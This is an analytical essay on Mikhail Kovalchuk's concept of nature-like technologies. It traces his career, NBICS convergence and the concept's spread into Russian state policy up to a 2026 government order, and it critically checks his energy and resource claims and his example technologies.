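# Mikhail Kovalchuk's concept of nature-like technologies

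## Who Kovalchuk is and how the idea developed

The Russian physicist Mikhail Kovalchuk has promoted a programme centred on nature-like technologies (*prirodopodobnye tekhnologii*) since the early 2010s. He uses the term for technologies that reproduce the systems and processes of living nature in technical form and fit into the natural resource cycle, the closed circulation of matter and energy that he compares to a metabolism. He argues for them on the grounds that industrial civilization is using up the resources it depends on. Vladimir Putin used the phrase at the United Nations in 2015, it appears in two Russian national science strategies, and in February 2026 the Russian government issued an order with criteria for such technologies.

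Kovalchuk, born in Leningrad in 1946, is a crystallographer. He joined the Institute of Crystallography in Moscow in 1970, used standing X-ray waves to study the surface layers of semiconductors, and later became the institute's director. The physicist Yevgeny Velikhov then brought him to the Kurchatov Institute, the home of the Soviet atomic project. Kovalchuk first ran its synchrotron, an accelerator that produces intense X-rays for studying the structure of matter. He became director of the whole institute in 2005 and has been its president since December 2015. In the TASS interview *Mikhail Kovalchuk*, he told Andrey Vandenko that the Kurchatov Institute employed more than 12,000 people across its branches. From 2001 to 2012 he was also academic secretary of the president's council on science and education.

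His standing in the Academy of Sciences is weaker. In 2007 the Academy's presidium made him vice-president for nanotechnology, but only in an acting capacity, because the charter reserved the post for full members and Kovalchuk was a corresponding member, the lower rank. In May 2008 the Academy refused him full membership despite pressure from Putin, and in 2013 its members voted twice against keeping him as director of the Institute of Crystallography. Kovalchuk told Vandenko that the specialists in his own section had backed him almost unanimously, but that a general meeting of people from other fields had then turned him down after an orchestrated campaign, because someone believed he wanted the Academy's presidency. However, a Radio Liberty article that the portal Vechnaya Molodost reposted as *Official people of Mikhail Kovalchuk* (2016) describes him as a man of serious political weight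 who had gathered large funds and several strong institutes under the Kurchatov Institute. Accounts of that weight usually mention his brother Yuri, a financier nicknamed "Putin's personal banker".

### The vocabulary

Kovalchuk builds the idea on three terms. The biosphere is the part of the planet that living things occupy. The technosphere is everything humans have built, taken as one system alongside the biosphere. The term "noosphere" comes from the geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky, who used it for a state of the biosphere shaped mainly by human thought and work.

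Vernadsky thought the change was already under way. The United Nations Industrial Development Organization's *Nature-like and Convergent Technologies Driving the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2019) quotes him as writing that the biosphere of the twentieth century "is turning into the noosphere". People have yet to build Kovalchuk's "new noosphere", in which the technosphere would become an organic part of nature. Russia's science ministry later tried to define these terms in a draft strategy, which the lawyer Vyacheslav Agafonov discusses in *Environmental and Legal Regulation of the Use of Nature-like Technologies* (2025). The draft defines the noosphere as the stage at which human scientific and technological activity determines how the biosphere develops, and the nature-like technosphere as the part of the noosphere that people create with nature-like technologies. By that definition,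 a planet that industry had ruined would still be a noosphere, so only the adjective "nature-like" implies that the outcome is desirable.

The tool for building this technosphere is NBICS convergence, the merging of nano-, bio-, information, cognitive and socio-humanitarian sciences and technologies. Kovalchuk explained the parts in an April 2013 speech, which the journal Priroda printed in its special issue *To 70th Anniversary of National Research Centre "Kurchatov Institute"* (2013). The first four are rather like steps in making a single object. With nanotechnology, engineers construct a material from atoms and molecules. Biotechnology adds an organic component, such as a bio-organic detector on a semiconductor. Information technology lets the device process what it measures. Cognitive research, which studies consciousness, yields algorithms for what Kovalchuk calls the "animation" of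 the system.

The fifth field fits less easily with the other four. In the 2013 speech, it covers research on how people make decisions and on interfaces between humans and machines. In *Nature-like Technologies*, Kovalchuk, Naraikin and Yatsishina (2019) gave it a much larger role. (Oleg Naraikin is vice-president of the Kurchatov Institute; Ekaterina Yatsishina, a deputy director, has a degree in philosophy.) They expect human-like machines with elements of consciousness, then communities of such machines with social functions. They also think people will have to radically transform their own consciousness to use convergent technologies sensibly. An engineer could conceivably combine the first four fields in a laboratory, but changing human consciousness would involve society at large, and the article contains no method for doing it.

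Mihail Roco and William Bainbridge, two officials of the US National Science Foundation, introduced the four-letter label "NBIC" in 2002 in a report on converging technologies for improving human performance. Danilin (2017), in *Convergent (NBIC) Technologies*, traces the concept to American nanotechnology policy and to transhumanism, the movement for enhancing human beings by technical means. He judges that it never became fully operational and served mostly as a metaphor for the growing overlap between disciplines. Kovalchuk told Vandenko that he had already begun his own work when he learned of the Americans' at a conference in Switzerland in 2006, and that he claims no authorship of the idea. He added the S, and his programme came to be about repairing the relation between industry and nature rather than improving human performance.

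### From nanotechnology to a nature-like technosphere

That purpose took some years to appear. In April 2007 Putin held a meeting on nanotechnology at the Kurchatov Institute, and the presidential initiative "Strategy for the Development of the Nanoindustry" dates from the same year. Kovalchuk and colleagues later presented the initiative as Russia's first answer to the global challenge of the twenty-first century. This looks like hindsight, because the passage they quote, on a third stage that began in 2016, lists nanobiotechnology products, bionic hybrid devices and biorobotic systems but does not mention resources or natural cycles. Kovalchuk was also not the only one to look to nature as a model. The chemist Mikhail Alfimov had spoken of imitating it in a 2007 interview.

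Agafonov cites Kovalchuk's book *Ideology of Nanotechnologies* (second edition, 2011) for the claim that nanotechnology uses the same methods as nature. The example is additive manufacturing, in which a machine grows a part layer by layer, whereas older methods cut the part from a blank and waste the rest.

Early that year, in *Convergence of sciences and technologies*, Kovalchuk (2011) still described the main goal of convergence as "anthropomorphic technical systems similar to living natural constructions". The environmental argument is clearer in a second 2011 article that he wrote with Naraikin and Yatsishina on convergence and the formation of a new noosphere. In 2019 the three cited that article and Vernadsky to support their claim that industry's damage to the biosphere was nearing a critical threshold.

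UNIDO, drawing on the group's papers, traces the damage to the way science was divided. To study nature, people had to split it into segments simple enough to analyse, and these became the separate sciences. Industry then followed the same divisions. An engineer isolates one natural process, reproduces only the components needed for a product and ignores the rest, including whatever they did for the surrounding system. On this view, a technosphere assembled from such fragments cannot be brought into harmony with the biosphere, and technical remedies for global ecological problems have only local effects. Kovalchuk stresses convergence because, if dividing knowledge caused the damage, reuniting knowledge should help to end it.

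The trio set out the philosophical side of the idea in *The convergence of science and technology is a new stage*, published in the journal *Voprosy Filosofii* in March 2013. They credit the nanotechnology revolution with returning people to a perception of the world as a whole. In 2019 they cited the article for the claim that nature-likeness is a natural and lawful stage in human development. As evidence, they describe how natural philosophy split into physics, chemistry, biology and the humanities, and how linking sciences such as biochemistry and geochemistry began to rejoin the pieces in the late nineteenth century. Cognitive research, once done by linguists and psychologists, now relies on brain scanners. This history shows that disciplines combine, but it is much weaker evidence that the resulting technologies will close the resource cycle, because brain scanners, like cars, are products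 of the existing technosphere.

Alexei Grinbaum, a philosopher of science at the French atomic energy commission, made a related objection in the Radio Liberty article that Vechnaya Molodost reposted. He said that convergence happens when people make a particular product, such as a robot that interacts with humans, and that the disciplines involved keep their identity. He described the idea that all sciences are merging into one as political rhetoric.

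The April 2013 speech is the earliest of these texts to use the term itself. In it, Kovalchuk said that the main goal of the institute's NBIC centre, which he had set up a few years before, was to develop the foundations for "nature-like technologies and systems", and he spoke of nature-like ways of generating and consuming energy. But he later credited the phrase to Putin, telling Vandenko in 2016 that convergent technologies were now more often called nature-like, "using a well-coined phrase from Vladimir Putin". Putin's best-known use of the phrase came in September 2015, almost two years after Priroda had printed Kovalchuk's speech.

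### Into state policy

In his *Speech at the 70th session of the UN Assembly* (2015), delivered in New York on 28 September, Putin called for fundamentally new nature-like technologies that would not damage the surrounding world and would restore the balance between biosphere and technosphere that humans had upset. Kovalchuk and colleagues quote this passage. Few listeners abroad can have recognised "nature-like technologies" as a technical term. Pashley, in *At UN, Putin bids to sponsor climate forum*, reported the phrase as "new technologies inspired by nature" and noted that Putin gave little detail. Two days later Kovalchuk addressed the Federation Council, the upper house of Russia's parliament, and dwelt on the dangers of the same technologies. He and Naraikin developed that theme in a 2016 article for the journal *Security Index*, whose title refers to both new possibilities and new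 threats.

In January 2016 the Academy's president, Vladimir Fortov, sent the heads of its departments a draft concept for a strategy on convergent technologies. An interdepartmental working group had prepared the draft, which credited Kovalchuk with key elements. According to the article in Vechnaya Molodost, the draft implied that the field would receive 5 to 10 percent of state spending on civil science, out of existing budgets, and gave no concrete example of a result that convergence should produce. Mikhail Feigelman, deputy director of an institute of theoretical physics, called it an attempt to "trade air". He had a stake, since the money would have come from other researchers. Grinbaum, who had less to lose, said much of the text repeated American rhetoric from fifteen years earlier, though he found the last pages, on topics such as synthetic biology, closer to current science. The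 draft was expected at a meeting of the presidential council that month but was not on the agenda, by one account because several Academy departments had sent in negative reviews.

Russia's *Strategy for Scientific and Technological Development*, which Putin approved by decree in December 2016, mentions nature-like technologies but does not list them among its priorities, which it defines as the directions that receive staff, infrastructure and money first. Paragraph 20 lists seven priorities for the next 10 to 15 years. Nature-like technologies appear in paragraph 22, among subjects whose study becomes especially relevant "in the long term", alongside human-machine systems and the management of climate and ecosystems. Kovalchuk and colleagues nevertheless wrote in 2019 that the strategy had made them a strategic priority.

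Their article in the Academy's *Herald*, published in English as *Naturelike Technologies* (2019), contains the definition that later official texts adopted. It also ties the idea closely to Kovalchuk's own field. According to the article, existing instruments can show where the atoms in living matter are but are too slow to show them moving, and engineers need to watch nature assemble its objects before they can copy the process. The article proposes "4D crystallography", with time as the fourth dimension, and new synchrotron and neutron sources to carry it out. Gene editing would then provide the means to copy the process. Federal programmes for the new sources and for gene editing were in preparation, and the Kurchatov Institute was building the PIK neutron reactor and was to take part in the genetics programme. The scientific case for such instruments may be persuasive, but they would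 be useful to structural biology whether or not anyone ever built a nature-like technosphere.

The main international outlet for the idea was UNIDO's publication of the same year. It grew out of a September 2018 forum in Sochi, which UNIDO organised with the Kurchatov Institute and Russia's industry ministry, using Russian funding. In its acknowledgments, UNIDO thanks Kovalchuk, Naraikin and Yatsishina for research papers, and long stretches of the first chapter match their *Herald* article almost sentence for sentence. The publication therefore shows how far the concept spread, but it is poor evidence of independent agreement with it. In July 2019, Kovalchuk also spoke at the Global Manufacturing and Industrialization Summit. According to Invest in Regions' *Nature-Like Technologies* (2019), he repeated his warning about overconsumption and called for international norms to govern the new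 technologies because they make it possible to interfere in human activity.

Official interest grew sharply from 2023. On 2 November Putin signed Decree 818, which instructed the government to set principles and criteria for classifying technologies as nature-like, assess the state of the field and approve a plan for it. Later that month Kovalchuk told the Congress of Young Scientists that nature-like technologies should replace existing ones step by step. Agafonov notes that Kovalchuk's institute provides the scientific leadership for the plan and also monitors and evaluates the results, so the concept's chief advocate is also judging its success.

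In February 2024 a new science strategy raised the transition to nature-like technologies from a long-term research topic to a priority. It describes them in the words of the 2019 article but adds that they are to fit into "the natural environment" as well as the resource cycle. The President of Russia's *Priority Directions of Scientific and Technological Development* (2024), a decree issued in June, includes a list of 28 key technologies. Nature-like technologies are number 27, but the entry gives only their name. Synthetic biology and genetic engineering have an entry of their own, as do artificial intelligence and biotechnology. Kovalchuk treats all of these as ways of making technology nature-like, so it is unclear what else number 27 covers.

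Kovalchuk meanwhile linked the idea to bioeconomics, a newer policy theme. In November 2024 he took part in a congress session titled "Bioeconomics: The First Stage of Creating a Nature-Like Technosphere" (photograph by Bobylev, 2024, in *4th Young Scientists Congress. Bioeconomics*). Agafonov (2025) found that Russian legislation still had neither a full legal concept of nature-like technologies nor criteria for identifying them, and that the ministry's draft strategy had not been approved as of November 2024. The government issued the criteria in its February 2026 order, more than two years after Decree 818 called for them.

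## The argument that industrial civilization has exhausted its model

The case for a nature-like technosphere takes up barely two pages of the 2019 *Herald* article. Kovalchuk and colleagues do not number its steps, but it has four premises:

1. Mass consumption worked well enough while it served the "golden billion", a Russian expression for the people of the rich countries. Its spread to other countries is leading to resource collapse.
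2. The root cause is an antagonism between nature and the technosphere that has built up over 300 years.
3. More efficient energy generation cannot solve the problem, because consumption grows faster.
4. Nature runs a closed resource cycle, uses very little energy and knows no resource crises.

They conclude that civilization can escape only by building a nature-like technosphere. The Russian government's *Order No. 337-r* (2026) repeats most of this as its assessment of the present situation.

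### Scarcity and its cause

Kovalchuk and colleagues cite a growing struggle over dwindling resources, which they believe now dominates world politics, as evidence of approaching collapse. They name drinking water, food, biological resources and energy, but do not estimate how much of any of these is left. Conflict is weak evidence of exhaustion, because states also compete for plentiful resources when they want cheap or secure supplies. In his July 2019 speech, as Invest in Regions reported it, Kovalchuk added that people had consumed more oxygen in the past 50 years than in the previous millennia. That may be true, but a record rate of use does not mean that oxygen is close to running out. Oxygen makes up about 21 percent of the air, and burning fossil fuels removes only about four molecules of it per million molecules of air each year.

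*The Concept of Sustainable Development and the Real Challenges of Civilization*, by the chemist Vladimir Arutyunov (2021), traces the worry about resource collapse from Thomas Malthus to the computer models that the Club of Rome commissioned in the 1970s. The modellers concluded that humanity had outgrown the planet and would either collapse or have to reduce its demands deliberately. Arutyunov, who published in the same journal as Kovalchuk but does not name him, partly agrees. He doubts that ten billion people can coexist with enough wild ecosystems to keep the biosphere in balance. However, Arutyunov, who runs a laboratory that studies the oxidation of hydrocarbons, expects no global energy crisis in the foreseeable future, because the Earth's crust still holds enormous reserves of hydrocarbons, above all natural gas. "Resource collapse" therefore covers two claims, one about ecosystems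 and one about energy. Kovalchuk gives more weight to the claim about energy, although the claim about ecosystems is much stronger.

Kovalchuk dates the conflict between technology and nature to the steam engine. His Kurchatov Institute colleagues Gaeva and Vasilov (2022) defend that date most fully in *Conflict between the Biosphere and the Technosphere*. They argue that early farmers replaced wild ecosystems with fields and pastures, but the cycle of matter stayed closed because there were few farmers and other organisms could reuse their waste. Industry broke the cycle by extracting ever more material and making substances that no organism could use. Arutyunov replies that the conflict began with farming. He adds that by the end of the twentieth century agriculture, which runs on photosynthesis, was among the most wasteful and environmentally dangerous industries.

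The two accounts are compatible if nature could absorb the damage early farming did. Even so, Arutyunov's example poses a problem for Kovalchuk, since it suggests that basing an industry on living processes is not enough to reconcile it with nature.

### Energy supply and energy use

Kovalchuk and colleagues recount how physics gave people steam power, then electricity, then nuclear energy. They write that the efficiency of generation rose more than three million times over this period, yet consumption rose faster. The figure probably refers to the energy released per kilogram of fuel, since a kilogram of uranium-235 releases roughly three million times as much heat as a kilogram of coal. It cannot refer to efficiency in the usual sense, the share of energy that a machine turns into useful work, because a steam engine three million times less efficient than a modern power station would have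 done almost no useful work. Energy per kilogram of fuel and total consumption are different quantities, so it means little to say that one outgrew the other.

The sounder idea underlying this argument is that people tend to use more of whatever becomes cheaper. Computing is a recent example. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that the energy needed for an AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. Data centres nevertheless used 17 percent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and those built for AI used 50 percent more.

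This example also counts against Kovalchuk's remedy. He wants a revolution in how technology *consumes* energy, and the gains in AI are of that kind. If demand can outrun a tenfold improvement every year, computers as efficient as brains might lead people to run more computers. His best reply would be that nature-like technologies also fit into the resource cycle, so using more of them does no harm. But then his argument depends mainly on the closed cycle, and efficiency is secondary. He has also moved back towards energy supply. In November 2026 he named nuclear fusion as the key nature-like technology, according to *Fuel and Glucose from Waste* (Kashevarova, 2026), an interview for the news service Vesti.

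### One voice query and a litre of water

To show how wasteful the technosphere is, Kovalchuk and colleagues write that processing one simple voice query from a smartphone takes about 0.1 kilowatt-hours (kWh), enough to boil a litre of water. They give no source for the query's energy use, but they are right about the water, since heating a litre from 20 to 100 °C takes 4.19 kilojoules per degree, or about 335 kilojoules (0.093 kWh) in total.

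A voice query has two stages, recognizing the speech and producing an answer, and researchers have usually measured them separately. For speech recognition, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *NPUsper*, ran the speech model Whisper on a Samsung phone and recorded the power it drew above idle. *Safeguarding Privacy in Edge Speech Understanding with Tiny Foundation Models* (2025) measures a small device processing about six seconds of speech. *Child Speech Recognition in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) gives 32.3 watt-hours (Wh) per hour of audio for a large version of Whisper transcribing recordings in bulk.

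For the answer, Elsworth and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, measured text prompts to Google's Gemini in normal service. Bahi (2026), in *TokWatt*, collected 134 published estimates and adjusted them to cover the same parts of the system. The table's last column shows how many times larger the 2019 figure of 0.1 kWh (100 Wh) is.

| Task | Energy | 100 Wh is larger by a factor of |
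|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition on a phone, one pass over a short stretch of speech (Lee and colleagues) | 0.92 J (0.00026 Wh) | 390,000 |
| Six seconds of speech on a small device (*Safeguarding Privacy*) | 39 J (0.011 Wh) | 9,000 |
| Six seconds of speech, large model, in bulk (*Child Speech Recognition*) | 0.054 Wh | 1,900 |
| Median Gemini text prompt (Elsworth and colleagues) | 0.24 Wh | 420 |
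| Short chat answer (Bahi) | 0.34 Wh | 290 |
| Answer from a reasoning model (Bahi) | 4.7 Wh | 21 |
| Task delegated to a coding agent (Bahi) | 150 Wh | 0.7 |

Recognizing six seconds of speech with the large model and answering with a short text would together use about 0.4 Wh, roughly 1/250 of Kovalchuk's figure. This estimate is rough because live recognition is less efficient than bulk transcription and companies do not disclose the exact workloads behind their averages. Because of that missing detail, *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) uses the averages only as outside benchmarks.

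The sum also leaves out the phone and the network, but they use too little energy to explain the difference. In 2014 the IEA quoted a high estimate of about 5 kWh per gigabyte of internet data, including devices and data centres. At that rate, 0.1 kWh would carry 20 megabytes, while six seconds of uncompressed speech takes up about 0.2 megabytes. The article's age does not explain the figure either, since Google put a web search at 0.3 Wh in 2009.

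The size of the error matters when people make billions of queries. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026) estimates that mass use at 0.3 Wh per query consumes 750 megawatt-hours a day. At 0.1 kWh per query, the same use would consume about 91 terawatt-hours a year, almost a fifth of what all the world's data centres used in 2025.

Kovalchuk could find a better example today in coding agents, which call a model many times to finish one job and use more than 0.1 kWh per job. Bahi calculates that if a billion people each delegated ten such jobs and asked for twenty short answers a day, their requests would draw about 63 gigawatts on average, close to the expected consumption of all data centres in 2026. Bahi offers this as an illustration of scale, and the estimate for agents comes from the usage logs of two people.

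### The 30 percent claim

Kovalchuk and colleagues also cite the IEA's *More Data, Less Energy* (2014) for the claim that networked devices, communication networks and data centres would consume more than 30 percent of the world's electricity by 2025. In that report, the IEA projected that networked devices in homes and offices would use 1,140 TWh by 2025, equal to 6 percent of world electricity consumption at the time of the report. It put the 2013 consumption of all information and communication technology, including networks and data centres, at 1,560 TWh, about 8 percent of the world total.

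The IEA called that estimate conservative and warned that actual demand "could be in the region of 30% higher". That would have meant about 2,000 TWh, or a little over 10 percent. Somebody may have turned "30 percent higher" into a share of 30 percent, though this is only a guess.

The claim has also failed as a forecast. The world consumed 28,600 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026), so 30 percent would be nearly 8,600 TWh. Data centres used 485 TWh, or 1.7 percent, though the IEA elsewhere gives 1.5 percent. Adding the 1,140 TWh it had projected for devices brings the total to about 1,600 TWh, under 6 percent. Communication networks would have to account for the remaining 7,000 TWh or so, but in 2013 networks and data centres together used only about 640 TWh. The IEA expects data centres to use only about 3 percent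 of the world's electricity even in 2030.

The February 2026 order nevertheless repeats the sentence almost word for word, except that the 30 percent share, a prediction in 2019, is now a level that the sector "already exceeds".

### Nature's cycle and the human brain

Nature's resource cycle is only partly closed. Energy passes through it, arriving as sunlight and leaving as heat, while matter circulates with some losses. Coal, oil and gas come from dead organisms that other organisms did not break down, so industrial civilization has been running on matter lost from the natural cycle.

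Living things have also caused crises. During the Great Oxidation Event, about 2.4 billion years ago, oxygen that photosynthetic bacteria had been releasing as waste began to build up in the atmosphere. It was poisonous to many of the organisms then alive. Mass extinctions are a less direct counterexample. The worst, about 252 million years ago, wiped out most marine species, but geologists attribute it mainly to volcanic eruptions. Life recovered over the following millions of years, but without those species. Kovalchuk's claim that nature has no resource crises is therefore plausible only for life as a whole, not for a single species such as humans, whose survival is the concern here.

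Gaeva and Vasilov are more careful, calling natural processes "almost" completely closed. They cite estimates that the biosphere recycles matter more than ten times as fully as the technosphere, with a fifteenth of the energy intensity. This comparison can hold despite the Great Oxidation Event, and it is reason enough to study nature.

Nature's efficiency depends on what one measures, and engineers would learn more from plants about recycling materials than about capturing energy. Green plants turn about 1 percent of the sunlight that reaches them into chemical energy, by Arutyunov's figure, while ordinary solar panels turn about 20 percent into electricity. But a plant builds and repairs itself from air, water and soil, and rots when it dies, whereas a panel needs mines and a factory, and somebody has to dispose of it.

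Kovalchuk's favourite example of efficiency is the brain. In 2019 he and his colleagues wrote that it consumes no more than 30 watts, against tens of megawatts for a supercomputer, and that all the computers in the world do not match the efficiency of an average person's brain. In the November 2026 interview he gave the figure as 10 watts. An adult at rest uses roughly 100 watts, and the brain accounts for about a fifth of that. The standard estimate is therefore about 20 watts, which is consistent with the 2019 figure but about twice the later one. The discrepancy barely affects the comparison, since a supercomputer draws about a million times as much power as a brain.

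Comparing power alone is not very informative, however, because supercomputers and brains do different work. The largest supercomputers perform more than a billion billion calculations a second, while a person may need a minute to multiply two four-digit numbers. A fairer comparison is the energy that a machine and a brain use on a task both can do. A brain running at 20 watts uses 0.33 Wh in a minute, about as much as a chatbot needs for a short answer. Most people would take several minutes to write an answer of that length, so the machine uses less energy on this task. This comparison leaves out the energy used to train the model, but also the energy used for the person's schooling and by the rest of the body. For other tasks, such as learning a new skill from a few examples, the brain may still be far more efficient.

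The brain shows that 20 watts can be enough for perception, movement and general reasoning. This is a good reason to build neuromorphic hardware, which imitates neurons, but it does not support the idea that a steelworks or a power station should imitate living things.

### Whether there is only one way out

Removing the faulty figures does not weaken the worry about spreading consumption, which never relied on them, or the claim that industry disrupts natural cycles of matter. Without the figures, the premise about energy is only that demand generally tends to grow as efficiency improves. The claim that nature has no resource crises fails for separate reasons, but the comparison with industry still holds. Together, these points are a good reason to waste less and recycle more, but they do not show that only a technosphere modelled on living nature would be enough.

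There are at least three other candidates. The first is renewable energy. *Global electricity demand to keep growing robustly through 2026 despite economic headwinds*, from the IEA, lists renewables with gas and nuclear power among the sources set to meet rising demand, and silicon solar panels and wind turbines do not copy organisms. The second is recycling, although Arutyunov warns that the energy and materials needed to clean up waste rise exponentially as the cleaning becomes more thorough. The third is decoupling, in which an economy grows without using more resources. Arutyunov notes that the United States has kept its energy use almost flat while its output grew, but this example covers only one country and one resource, and a country can also lower its energy use by importing goods it once made.

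Kovalchuk could answer that recycling and solar power are also borrowed from nature, as Gaeva and Vasilov say of the circular economy. But if every technology that eases the pressure on resources counts as nature-like, the claim that only nature-like technologies can ease it is true by definition and doesn't help engineers decide what to build. If the term requires imitation of living systems, the claim is no longer true by definition, and Kovalchuk would have to show why the other options must fail. The 2019 article does not discuss them.

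Arutyunov objects to the hope of harmony on different grounds. He argues that as matter grows more complex, from atoms to cells to societies, it must exchange energy more intensively with its surroundings to hold off disorder. Civilization is the most complex system known, so it can develop only by using ever more energy, whatever the source. All of that energy ends up as heat. By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, a body radiates energy at a rate proportional to the fourth power of its temperature, so a planet that has to shed more heat must become warmer. He writes that communities that did reach "full harmony" with their surroundings stopped developing as a result. He advises preparing for a changing climate and no longer trying to control it.

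The physics is correct, but the effect is tiny for now. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. The heat the Earth radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so a small percentage increase in heat raises that temperature by about a quarter of that percentage, which is about 0.01 °C here. If energy use grew by 2 percent a year, the effect would take more than two centuries to reach 1 °C. Today's warming comes overwhelmingly from greenhouse gases. Arutyunov rejects this finding of mainstream climate science, and his advice on climate depends on that rejection.

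His own numbers also give one reason to doubt his link between complexity and energy. He estimates that the biosphere processes information 15 orders of magnitude faster than all the world's computers. Yet the 200 billion tonnes of plant matter that he says grow each year store energy at only about 100 terawatts, some five times the rate at which humanity uses it. This supports Kovalchuk's view that a very complex system can run on modest power, though neither man has shown that an industrial economy could do the same.

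## What counts as a nature-like technology

Whether nature-like technologies are the only way out depends on which technologies the term excludes. In their 2019 article, Kovalchuk and colleagues say that a nature-like technology must reproduce systems and processes of living nature and fit into the natural resource cycle. They don't explain how to tell whether a technology fits. The most natural reading is that a technology fits if it uses materials that nature renews and leaves waste that organisms can use. UNIDO's English version calls the cycle a "natural resource flow", which is looser still because an oil well is also part of a flow.

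A technology can meet one condition without the other. The Swiss engineer George de Mestral modelled Velcro on the burrs that stuck to his dog, but manufacturers make it from nylon and polyester, which hardly any organisms can digest. A wooden watermill runs on flowing water and rots once abandoned, but it doesn't copy any living thing.

### Biomimicry, bionics and the circular economy

The two conditions have separate histories. *The Role of Nature-like Technologies in Implementing Sustainable Development of Industrial Systems* (Barsegyan, Shinkevich and Galimulina, 2025) traces the concept to Vernadsky and to two Western ideas. One is biomimicry, the American writer Janine Benyus's term for deliberately borrowing nature's solutions. A designer can copy a natural form, a process or the organisation of a whole ecosystem. The other is Cradle to Cradle, in which Michael Braungart and William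 McDonough ask designers to choose materials that can become "food" for a new cycle once a product wears out. The paper treats the two as complementary, with biomimicry supplying ideas and Cradle to Cradle supplying the system those ideas must fit into.

Kovalchuk's definition roughly combines these ideas. Even the combination is not entirely new, because an engineer who copies an ecosystem, as Benyus suggests, also copies its recycling. Kovalchuk differs mainly in scale, since he wants to rebuild the whole technical base of civilization this way.

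Bionics is the older engineering practice of copying living mechanisms, and it sets no requirements for resource use. In *Biosystem Concept of Innovative Development of Mining Technologies*, the mining specialists Galchenko and Kalabin (2023) use it to distinguish technologies that duplicate a living process from those that cannot have a biological counterpart. They place mining, metallurgy, energy, construction and machine building in the second group. For these industries they propose copying only the organisation of an ecosystem, with parts of a mine acting as producers, consumers and decomposers. This may be good advice for a mine, but here the imitation of nature is only an analogy.

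The circular economy requires only that materials stay in use. A foundry can melt down the same aluminium repeatedly without returning it to nature or copying an organism, so aluminium recycling is circular but not nature-like in the 2019 sense. Gaeva and Vasilov blur this distinction when they call an economy that borrows nature's cyclic principle "biomimetic".

### The criteria of February 2026

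The government could have settled these questions in Order No. 337-r. Parts of the order follow the 2019 article almost word for word, including the sentence about restoring nature's "metabolism". The government added to that sentence the aim of turning nature into "a direct productive force", a phrase Agafonov had already found in the science ministry's draft strategy.

The order sets two principles. A nature-like technology reproduces the functions of "natural objects and processes" using regularities found in nature, and it fits into the natural resource cycle without upsetting the cycle's stability and balance. The first principle drops the word "living", which still appears in the order's passage on risks and in its appendix, so the change may not have been deliberate. It greatly widens the definition, because natural objects and processes include nonliving ones such as stars and forest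 fires.

Six criteria follow. The general ones are:

- an effective response to modern challenges and threats, "including hybrid ones";
- less harm to the environment, including through energy and resource efficiency;
- restoration of the disrupted natural resource cycle.

The special ones are:

- methods that carry out the processes underlying natural systems, at levels from the organism down to the "submolecular";
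- natural or nature-like components in the design;
- integration into natural ecosystems.

None of the six criteria has a threshold or a method of measurement, and the order contains no rule for combining them. If meeting one criterion is enough, an LED lamp qualifies because it saves energy, and so does an air-defence radar because it responds to threats. If a technology must meet all six, hardly any will qualify. The criterion about components is also circular, since an official would need to know what "nature-like" means before applying it.

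### Kovalchuk's examples

Kovalchuk's own examples come mostly from the Fourth International Forum of Nature-like Technologies, which the Kurchatov Institute held in Moscow from 9 to 13 November 2026. According to Gritsenko's Izvestia article *Natural Selection* (2026), participants discussed medicine, materials for microelectronics, and humanoid robots for space. The table compares Kovalchuk's examples with both definitions.

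| Example | Imitates living nature (2019) | Fits the resource cycle (both) | Reproduces a natural function (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker on a biofuel cell | Yes | The fuel does, the device does not | Yes |
| Farm waste into glucose and acids | Uses organisms or their enzymes | Largely | Yes |
| Microalgae that absorb carbon dioxide | Uses organisms | Yes, if nutrients are recycled | Yes |
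| 3D printing in metal or plastic | Barely | No | Loosely |
| Nuclear fusion | No | No | Yes, that of stars |
| Fusion-fission hybrid | No | No | Each part does, the combination does not |

Kovalchuk told Kashevarova that a biofuel cell works on the principle of a living cell, and that its first simple use would be a pacemaker with no battery: "you ate, and it is fed". In a typical glucose cell, an enzyme on one electrode strips two electrons from each glucose molecule. The electrons do electrical work as they travel through a wire to a second electrode, where they combine with oxygen and hydrogen ions to form water. A living cell also passes electrons from food to oxygen, but it uses the energy to make ATP, the molecule that powers most of its activity.

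A pacemaker needs only about 10 microwatts. A cell that runs at half a volt and takes two electrons from each glucose molecule would supply that with about 1.6 milligrams of glucose a day, a trivial amount for the body. Durability is the harder problem, because enzymes on an electrode tend to fail within months, while a pacemaker battery lasts about ten years.

Kovalchuk and colleagues reported in 2019 that they had built and tested a prototype, but did not give its power output. Three of the four papers they cited for it concern bacteria-powered cells, which a surgeon could not simply place in the bloodstream. Under the 2026 order, researchers working on microbial cells are to produce only experimental samples that power environmental sensors in rainwater, ponds and simulated sewage. For implantable cells, they are only to have "formed approaches".

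The device is nevertheless a good example of imitation. It does much less for the resource cycle, because it replaces one small battery a decade and the rest of the pacemaker still comes from mines and factories.

Kovalchuk's best example is converting crop and livestock waste into glucose, and then into lactic and succinic acid, which he called the basis of all chemistry. The process is well understood. Straw contains cellulose, a chain of glucose units that enzymes can break apart. Microbes then ferment the glucose into acids, from which chemists can make plastics and solvents. The carbon comes from the air and can return there, but farmers who sell all their straw deprive the soil of organic matter.

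However, manufacturers have made lactic acid by fermentation since the 1880s, so the label adds little to the existing term "biotechnology". Kovalchuk told Kashevarova that green chemistry was "not far off", but at the opening of a forum the same day he argued that such a leap required rebuilding the whole system of science and education (Serikova, 2026, *Kurchatov Genomic Forum Opened in Moscow*).

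**Microalgae.** Algae take up carbon dioxide as they grow, and producers can turn them into biodiesel. Burning the fuel releases the same carbon, so it can at best be carbon-neutral. Kovalchuk added that a small volume of algae, for which he gave no figure, absorbs the carbon dioxide one person exhales in a day, and that this would be useful on a spacecraft. A person exhales roughly a kilogram of carbon dioxide a day, enough to grow about half a kilogram of dry algae. At a typical yield of one gram per litre per day, that takes some 500 litres, though the best reactors need much less. The algae would store energy at about 140 watts, and if they captured 5 percent of the light they received, they would need nearly 3 kilowatts of light per person.

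Strictly speaking, neither the algae nor the fermentation reproduces living nature in technical form, because living organisms or their enzymes carry out the processes. The order's criterion about natural components fits them better than the 2019 definition does.

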